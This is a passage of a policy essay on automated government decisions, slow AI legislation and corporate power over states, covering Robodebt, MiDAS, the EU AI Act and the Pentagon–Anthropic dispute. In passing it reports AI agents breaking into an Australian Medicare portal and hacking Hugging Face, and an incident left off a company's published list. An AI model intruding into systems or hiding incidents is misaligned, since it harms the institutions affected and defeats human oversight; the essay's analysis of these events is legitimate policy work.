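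Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, didn't answer her questionnaire, and the agency charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted sometimes deleting the agency's emails, because her benefits had ended in 2013 and she wasn't seeking more. Many people had even less chance to reply. In another opinion in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system searched six years of past claims and sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used.

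Replying promptly did not always help. When Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, he protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It withdrew the accusation that September (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, after nearly two years of lawsuits, complaints and critical reporting. The federal government was also looking into its methods. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that a later review reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had also played a part. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrongful. The often-quoted error rate of 93%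 comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

Most people whose cases the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, and some had not been overpaid at all. Intent mattered because the fraud penalty could turn a debt of $1,000 into one of $5,000. According to an earlier update from the State of Michigan (2017), 72% of the reversals in one batch involved averaged wages, much the same mistake as in Robodebt.

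The error rate was lower where staff took part, which suggests that human review helped, though staff may also have received different kinds of cases. But at 44%, it was still very high. Staff often applied the same rules as the computer, under which an unanswered questionnaire proved fraud, so their approval added little. The court also described advice from the consulting company CSG, which had recommended that examiners review the system's decisions. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the finding too punitive. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove this kind of human restraint.

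Compensating victims took much longer than switching the system off. A settlement in January 2017 stopped the agency from collecting the disputed debts until staff had reviewed each case, and a new state law banned fraud findings based only on computer mismatches. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to sue the state for damages. An earlier ruling had rejected the claim of one of the three original plaintiffs because he filed it more than six months after he first lost money. About 3,200 people shared a $20 million settlement in 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

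### How far the public corrected these systems

All three governments eventually stopped what they were doing and repaid at least some of the money. A sceptic of gradual disempowerment can fairly treat this as evidence that democratic institutions work. The people harmed had little money, and many were out of work, so the state gained relatively little from them. Yet despite the governments' powerful officials and expensive software, judges ruled for them, parliaments investigated, and an opposition party thought their treatment would help it win an election.

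The less hopeful reading is that correction took years, even though the mistakes were easy to understand. A newspaper could explain income averaging in a paragraph, and a judge could check it with simple arithmetic. The people who exposed the errors also worked outside the systems they criticised. A reporter at *Trouw* didn't depend on the tax office's model to find out what the office was doing. If courts, newsrooms and opposition parties all came to rely on similar AI systems, that independence would be harder to maintain.

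Both readings are partly right, but neither proves much about advanced AI. A capable modern system would probably account for changes in casual workers' pay from fortnight to fortnight, so it should make fewer crude mistakes. Its remaining mistakes might be harder to find because no short rule would explain them. Better systems could therefore wrong fewer people but make it harder for each of them to prove that the decision was wrong.

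Automation also wasn't the only cause. Software didn't lead Dutch judges to accept the unfair repayments or Australian officials to conceal legal advice. It mainly let agencies accuse more people than their staff could have investigated, and left the accused to find the errors. A government determined to be harsh could do some of this with paper forms, but it would have to hire many more people, some of whom would probably object.

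### Where automation has helped

CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the royal commission's view that automated systems, "when done well", can make services faster and more accessible. The commission did not advise governments to give up automation. Officials can also treat people badly without automation, often by making them ask for things they are already owed.

People in Michigan with old criminal convictions could once clear their records only by applying to a court. The law professors J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that just 6.5% of those eligible did so within five years, mostly because the others never applied. In April 2023 the state began clearing eligible records automatically, without requiring an application, and officials expected more than a million people to benefit.

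During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning to decide who should receive emergency cash. The system estimated poverty from satellite images and mobile phone use. Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2022 that it wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than the simpler options the government was considering, which chose recipients by where they lived. It would have done worse than a full national register of household incomes, but Togo didn't have one, so the fair comparison is with what officials could otherwise have done at the time.

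Too little automation can also be costly. The Detroit Free Press reported that Michigan's unemployment agency, which had run MiDAS, later paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic. The agency had switched off a fraud-detection tool for a time. The governor then told it to consistently use such a tool to flag claims for further review before payment. Used this way, the software can delay an honest claimant's payment but can't rule that she committed fraud.

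Amsterdam found that a system was unfair before relying on it. The city spent years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation, consulted critics and tried to remove bias. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, the model showed new biases in a live trial and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. The Dutch scandal had presumably made officials more careful. The city also had to keep enough caseworkers to compare with the model, and be willing to write off the money it had already spent.

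If Michigan's record-clearing system clears a record by mistake, the person has nothing to contest, while a false finding of fraud by MiDAS can lead to someone losing their home. Automation that grants people benefits or rights therefore needs fewer safeguards than automation that takes them away.

### Announcements and delegated power in 2025 and 2026

Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. "Informs" can mean anything from summarising a letter to settling a case, and governments have an incentive to exaggerate modest uses.

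Albania's AI "minister" is the best-known example. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella, a digital assistant, had already been helping people use the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, and his announcement did not itself give it the legal power to award contracts. Giving it that power would not necessarily remove corruption either, because somebody has to build the system and set its criteria. In December 2025, a court placed the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

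In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest changes. The government said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. It later announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Human rulers would still approve the laws, so formally the AI would only draft and advise. It could gain influence over the laws if ministers stopped reading what they approved. But Emirati voters would lose little power, because they elect only half of an advisory council and cannot remove the government.

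US federal agencies offer better evidence of everyday use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2025 that reported uses of AI at eleven agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, had risen from 32 to 282. Many of these were office tasks such as searching and summarising documents, so the totals are weak evidence about who makes decisions. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply extra safeguards, including human oversight and a way to appeal, when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people.

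In January 2026, private companies in six states started using AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for certain treatments. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, an incentive similar to the one the Dutch inquiry criticised. Whether the clinician really decides depends on how much time she has for each case and how often she overrules the software.

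In 2025, ProPublica reported another case, at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). A member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had used AI to label contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them. The tool read only the beginning of each contract and sometimes invented its value, listing contracts worth about $35,000 as worth $34 million. The VA said that staff reviewed the results before cancelling anything. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had already cancelled, but couldn't establish how far the tool had influenced each decision, which makes the cancellations harder to challenge.

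The clearest transfer of authority may be in Australia. An opinion article by a critic in The New Daily (2026) describes new assessment programmes for vulnerable people in which even a tribunal reviewing a decision can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that description is right, people can appeal, but nobody hearing the appeal can replace the system's decision with a different one. A reviewer could at least correct false information before the second assessment.

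The royal commission recommended in 2023 that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, and that governments should publish the rules and consider an independent auditor. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had agreed to consider a legal framework. The New Daily reported that nothing had changed by April 2026, an example of the delays common in AI legislation.

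### Facial recognition and protest in China

The victims of Robodebt and MiDAS could complain publicly, organise and sue, but a government could also use AI to make organising harder. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies this through facial recognition and protest in China.

One study combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition software in the three months after unrest in their area. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests they wanted the software to watch public places.

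It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest. Places buy surveillance when they expect trouble, and protests often die down on their own, so a simple comparison could mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather outside but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They found that weather favourable to protest increased unrest by less in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition.

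This test doesn't completely isolate the software's effect. Places that bought more facial recognition might also have improved their policing in other ways. They might also have censored local news more effectively, leaving some protests out of the data. The paper tested several alternative explanations, such as differences in local wealth, and still found the same pattern, but it acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest.

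The study also found that companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. A government that buys AI to control protest can therefore strengthen its AI industry, which can then sell it better tools.

For a democratic public, this is more a warning about how AI could be used than a measure of the public's own risk. China had no competitive national elections to lose, and human police still had to act on what the cameras recorded. Surveillance also did not prevent every large protest. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid-19 restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of the protesters.

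## Why laws fall behind AI, and what the delay costs voters

China's local governments could buy facial recognition software within months of a protest, but Australia still had no law on automated decisions almost three years after the Robodebt inquiry. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws that govern it. A state can acquire AI by signing a contract, but citizens control its use mostly through legislation, which takes much longer.

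In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, explained why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right time. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but can't yet tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, people have arranged so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town council in 1910 could have kept cars out of the centre with one by-law, but its members could hardly have foreseen smog, or suburbs that no bus serves. By 1970 the council knew about both problems, but banning cars had become much harder because half the town drove to work.

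Collingridge's dilemma affects the two routes differently. People already know what a coup is, so a parliament can decide whom military drones should obey without waiting for more evidence, as long as it decides before the army has bought thousands of them. Gradual disempowerment is harder to legislate against, because nobody can tell in advance which of a hundred ordinary software contracts will leave a ministry unable to plan without its supplier, and by the time somebody can, the ministry's own planners have left.

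### Why legislatures are slow

Legislative procedure gives many people the power to delay. In the United States, a bill normally needs approval from a committee, the full House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president can then veto it. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Later that month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

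Legislators also know less about AI than the companies they want to regulate. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer tried to educate his colleagues about AI but did much of this in private, so voters could not hear what the senators learned or from whom. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the closed-door approach a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

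Even basic facts can reach governments late. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

Legal definitions can also become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the rule may not cover it. The drafters foresaw this and let the European Commission adjust the threshold without a new act, so careful drafting can reduce the problem. House Speaker Mike Johnson said one reason Congress had not acted was that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals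 a House task force had made less than two years earlier. That reasoning could justify waiting indefinitely, because the next proposals will become outdated as well.

Competition between countries adds to the delay. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump described AI as a race with China that would have a winner, a loser and no "second place". A country that regulates alone risks losing investment, while its rivals gain some of the added safety without regulating. US states have similar worries about one another. Fear of losing investment can delay a law even if few companies would leave.

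Politicians also tend to deal first with problems that voters can see. The same week, with the eleven AI bills still waiting, the House passed a bill on who pays for the new power that data centres need. People get an electricity bill every month, but few ever find out how an agency's software scored them.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that gradual disempowerment would happen mainly through policy myopia, in which dramatic short-term problems crowd out slower and larger ones. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that choose what people see would cause this by favouring whatever holds people's attention. Agencies would keep moving their analysts to the latest emergency until nobody was left who could plan ahead or challenge an AI system's advice. Meanwhile, the systems would keep applying values their designers had given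 them decades earlier.

Sahoo's simulations put the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a procedure for contesting decisions. Sahoo wrote the equations behind these numbers and used no data from real governments, so the simulations illustrate the argument but don't test it. The argument's most doubtful claim is that a rational institution would not pay to rebuild expertise it had lost. Amsterdam, for example, kept its welfare caseworkers while it tested a model that might have done some of their work.

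A visible crisis can also speed up lawmaking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents followed. By mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposite parties, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A slower change, such as a ministry gradually losing its planners, may never cause a panic that pushes lawmakers to act.

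### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The AI Act is a good case for measuring delay because its stages have fixed dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on the main terms |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
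| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring, public benefits and policing |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

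The Commission's 2021 draft mostly sorted AI systems by what people used them for, which left no obvious place for a model that could be used for many purposes. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators spent much of 2023 arguing about how to cover such models.

The high-risk duties matter most to someone contesting an official decision. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, and public bodies must assess how using them could affect people's rights. The model in the Dutch childcare scandal would probably have counted as high-risk. The cabinet resigned over that scandal in January 2021, nearly seven years before the duties will begin.

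The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates. The Commission had proposed a postponement partly to reduce the burden on European businesses, and partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. If the duties had applied without those standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply. The delay also had a downside, which a calculation can roughly indicate.

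The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The duties for uses such as public benefits were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. If Epoch AI's rate holds, the cost will fall roughly 30-fold over that period. An agency that could afford to have AI assess 10,000 benefit claims in August 2026 could assess about 300,000 for the same money when the duties begin.

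Real agencies will expand more slowly than that, because they also pay for procurement, data and training, which don't get 13 times cheaper each year. The duties also remain useful, since a rule about human oversight works just as well when the software costs less. But the calculation suggests that many more people could face these systems before the duties protect them.

Delaying the start of the duties lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The 2024 Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

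### American law at the end of 2026

The United States has no general AI statute. Congress has passed narrow laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. States have done more. California, for instance, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Most state legislation covers narrower matters, such as chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

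Federal law outranks state law, and some companies and politicians want a single national rule to replace a patchwork of state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the attempts:

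- In December 2025, an executive order created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, invited comments on a draft statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's.

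Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. No court had settled the question by late November 2026.

Federal pressure may have helped undo Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department backed lawsuits against the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The original had already been postponed and was due to take effect about six weeks later, so its protections never applied. The lawsuits weren't the only cause, since the governor had wanted changes from the day he signed the original.

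In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. For example, if federal law gave companies ten days to report an incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow thirty.

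Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Before they chose their Senate leader, one of their senators, John Hickenlooper, sent them a letter complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly". The letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) proposes a special committee on AI to help the Senate keep up. Hickenlooper put the party's likely maximum at 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so unless he changes his mind or many Republicans defy him, he could block a bill until he leaves office in 2029. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says a federal standard is possible but doesn't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

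### The White House commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Their companies accepted four voluntary steps:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended.
2. Give a team enough authority to prevent models from breaking into computer systems.
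3. Hire an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work.
4. Have a committee of the company's own board review the reports.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but didn't describe any. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the company's directors would be told, but voters might not find out.

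Supporters see the commitment as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said so at the White House, and the signatories wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions open. A few years of voluntary audits could show legislators which checks work before they make any compulsory.

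An earlier pledge gives reason to doubt that Congress will legislate soon. In 2023, AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangerous uses, among other things. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended to keep those promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Three years later, Congress had passed no such law, and the next president accepted another set of promises. Rugaber and his colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised in 2026.

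### What voters lose while they wait

Where no statute applies, AI companies are governed largely by their own rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards body since July 2026 that would decide, among other things, how companies should report incidents. OpenAI left the Australian break-in off a list of incidents it published that September. A legislature could require companies to report every break-in to the affected government, whereas private rules let the companies decide what counts as an incident.

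Private rules also shape decisions in individual cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, because both apply general principles to cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a benefits agency uses a commercial model to judge whether a claimant had a "reasonable excuse" for sending a form late. The answer may depend partly on principles that the model's developer wrote. If voters dislike how a court reads the phrase, they can press parliament to amend the statute, but they have no vote on the developer's principles. The developer can change those principles within weeks, faster than a parliament can usually amend a statute, whether it is correcting a bad rule or dropping a good one.

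Delay also makes the public's eventual decision more expensive to carry out. Imagine that in 2026 voters elect a party that promises to have human caseworkers decide every benefit claim. The agency employs 2,000 caseworkers, so keeping the promise would cost little. But the law takes four years to reach a final vote, and by then software decides most claims and only 200 caseworkers remain. Parliament can still pass the law, but the agency would have to find and train 1,800 people while claimants wait. Voters therefore have less choice than they had in 2026, and parliament may well settle for a weaker rule.

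Delay could be more harmful when the threat is a coup. Before an army buys armed drones, parliament can easily pass a law requiring two separate officials to authorise their use inside the country. Once the drones are in service under the president's sole control, parliament has to ask him to give up power he already holds.

American voters had made their general wishes about AI fairly clear by late 2026. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. More than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But "guardrails" can mean many things, and people who want them may disagree about any particular bill. Some of the delay therefore comes from real disagreement, and some from obstruction, including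 lobbying by AI companies.

### When delay does less harm, or some good

Older laws can still cover AI where no AI statute exists. Australian judges ended Robodebt using ordinary benefits law, and Michigan's victims sued under the state constitution. In December 2023, the EU's highest court applied a 2016 data protection law to a German company that calculated credit scores. The court held that producing a score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, even though the lenders formally made the choice. After the Hugging Face hack, a legal group sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law and argued that the company couldn't escape liability by saying that its agents had acted on their own.

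General laws are of limited use here because courts usually need a victim and a broken rule before they can act. In the opening example, the housing ministry would have broken no rule, and there would be no victim to bring a case.

Waiting can also produce better laws. If the EU had adopted its 2021 draft AI act within a year, the act would have hardly covered systems like ChatGPT, which was released soon afterwards. Britain regulated self-propelled vehicles early. From 1865 the law required somebody to walk ahead of each one on the road, and Parliament didn't free light cars from such rules until 1896. An early law does less damage if legislators must review it by a set date, though they can also use the review to weaken it, as Colorado's experience suggests.

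The EU can act quickly. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised fake pictures of women and children, which caused an international outcry. A ban on "nudification" apps, which legislators added to the Digital Omnibus, began to apply less than a year later, on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The harm was obvious, the victims were sympathetic and hardly anyone defended the apps. The Omnibus also gave the makers of high-risk systems more time to comply.

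AI might help legislators keep up. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. A councillor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and it sorted them into much the same themes as officials did. The United Arab Emirates hopes for larger savings from its plan to use AI in drafting laws. A small parliamentary staff could use such tools to compare a bill with foreign laws or check an industry's claims, and so depend less on company experts.

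However, drafting is seldom the slow part of passing a law. The eleven House bills were already written but lacked floor time and enough support. Lobbyists can also use the same tools to produce more submissions than any committee could read.

Sahoo would go further and keep some decisions slow, arguing that people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop practising. Using AI to sort evidence seems compatible with that, provided members still debate the result.

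## How an AI company could come to outweigh a state

AI companies mostly write their own rules while parliaments deliberate. A parliament that acts later can change those rules only if the state is still the stronger party. The state is clearly larger, since no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, as 80,000 Hours points out. But a government can be a thousand times richer than a company and still have to give way to it, for instance if the company runs the only software that can pay pensions on time.

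### What "outweigh" could mean

A company could be stronger than a government in five separate ways:

- Money: it could outspend the government on things both of them want, such as engineers or computing power.
- Expertise: it could understand a subject so much better than officials do that they couldn't check what it told them.
- Services: it could run something the state can't do without for even a week.
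- Information: it could shape what voters and ministers read and believe.
- Force: it could control weapons or hacking tools that the police and army couldn't defeat.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) list similar kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. They apply the list to AI systems as well as companies, because they think some systems already act as centres of power. Authoritative power is probably the hardest for a company to acquire, since in a democracy only the state can normally make rules that bind everybody.

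A company can have one of these advantages without the others. The firm with the pension software, for example, might have modest profits and no influence over the news. Part of the worry about AI is that one company might gain several at once, because the same model could be used to write a ministry's budget, answer voters' questions and find weaknesses in the army's computers.

### Company money and state budgets

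Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is more than the German federal government's budget for the year, about €525 billion, and roughly a tenth of US federal spending. In the third quarter, the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier. If that growth rate continued, they would overtake US federal spending within five years, but their plans for the last quarter of 2026 imply little or no growth from the third quarter.

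These comparisons make the companies look more powerful than they are. A government collects taxes by law, while a company has to earn its investment back from customers who can refuse to buy. Comparing a company's sales with a country's GDP is also misleading, because GDP counts only the value each business adds. A shop that buys a television for $900 and sells it for $1,000 has sales of $1,000 but adds only $100 of value. Amazon sold about $638 billion of goods and services in 2024, but its profit was about $59 billion, a little over 1% of what the US federal government collected that year.

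The gap is much narrower for small states. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, more than New Zealand's government spends in a year. But New Zealand can raise its money again next year, while Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion for computing, about six times what it holds. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that $417 billion of this is for computing and infrastructure leases. Such a company has a lot of money but depends heavily on its suppliers.

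### Dependence on one supplier

A supplier gains leverage when replacing it becomes expensive. Suppose a tax office would have to spend 300 million to move its records and retrain its staff for a rival's system. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to 60 million a year more than the rival before switching would save the office money. It could also ask for something other than money, such as a milder law on AI audits. If the office then dismissed the staff who remembered how to work without the system, switching would cost even more.

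Ukraine's army depended in this way on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, during the war with Russia. In 2022 Musk refused a request to extend the service to the waters near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Ukraine had no substitute, so a foreign businessman set a limit on one of its military operations.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department had a similar dispute with an AI supplier in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared the use of Claude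 a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion.

President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors not to do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first penalties, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge* (2026).

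Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one version of the risk label and blocked both of the wider bans. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second version of the label, under a different law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation.

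Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

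By late November, the government had won the right to keep Claude out of military systems, but the Pentagon had not gotten the unrestricted use of Claude it first wanted. Anthropic had won protection from most of the wider punishment and kept its two bans. It lost a large customer and, by its own account, billions of dollars in business, but was still financially strong enough to plan a share sale.

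The state did fairly well because it could buy from somebody else. If Claude had been the only good enough system, the removal order would have hurt the army more than the company. The government was weaker on expertise. Its lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware. If the department can't inspect a model, it has to either trust the company selling it or refuse to buy it.

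The dispute is awkward for people worried about coups, because a supplier that refuses to let its AI watch citizens partly serves as a check on the government, like an officer who refuses an order. A government that can ruin such a supplier has weakened that check. But nobody elected Anthropic, and the appeals court majority wrote that in a republic the president and the secretary must balance the risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Either way, the limits on military AI came from a contract negotiation and a lawsuit, and Congress had little part in either.

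### Threatening to leave

A company can also press a government by threatening to leave. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that firms warn that compliance costs will drive AI development to places with looser rules. In May 2023, for instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed after the EU passed the law.

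Such threats are most convincing before a company builds anything. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in the 1970s. A mining company can demand low taxes while it is choosing between two countries, but it can't move the mine once it is dug, so the government can then raise the tax. Data centres are also hard to move, so the hundreds of billions that companies are now spending on them give some leverage to the places that host them. But the models are only files, which a company could copy abroad in an afternoon if export rules allowed it.

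A company can also stay where it is and withhold its service from one country. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news on its Australian service for about a week because parliament was about to make it pay publishers. The government amended the bill, Facebook restored the news, and parliament passed the law. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news there too. Most people would find it much harder to manage without an AI system that scheduled hospital operations than without news on Facebook, and a minister facing that threat might concede more than the Australian government did.

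### Lobbying and election spending

In the United States, companies and their executives can give unlimited sums to super PACs, campaign groups that may spend freely on an election as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two networks provided much of the money:

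- Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a winner who clearly shared its view.

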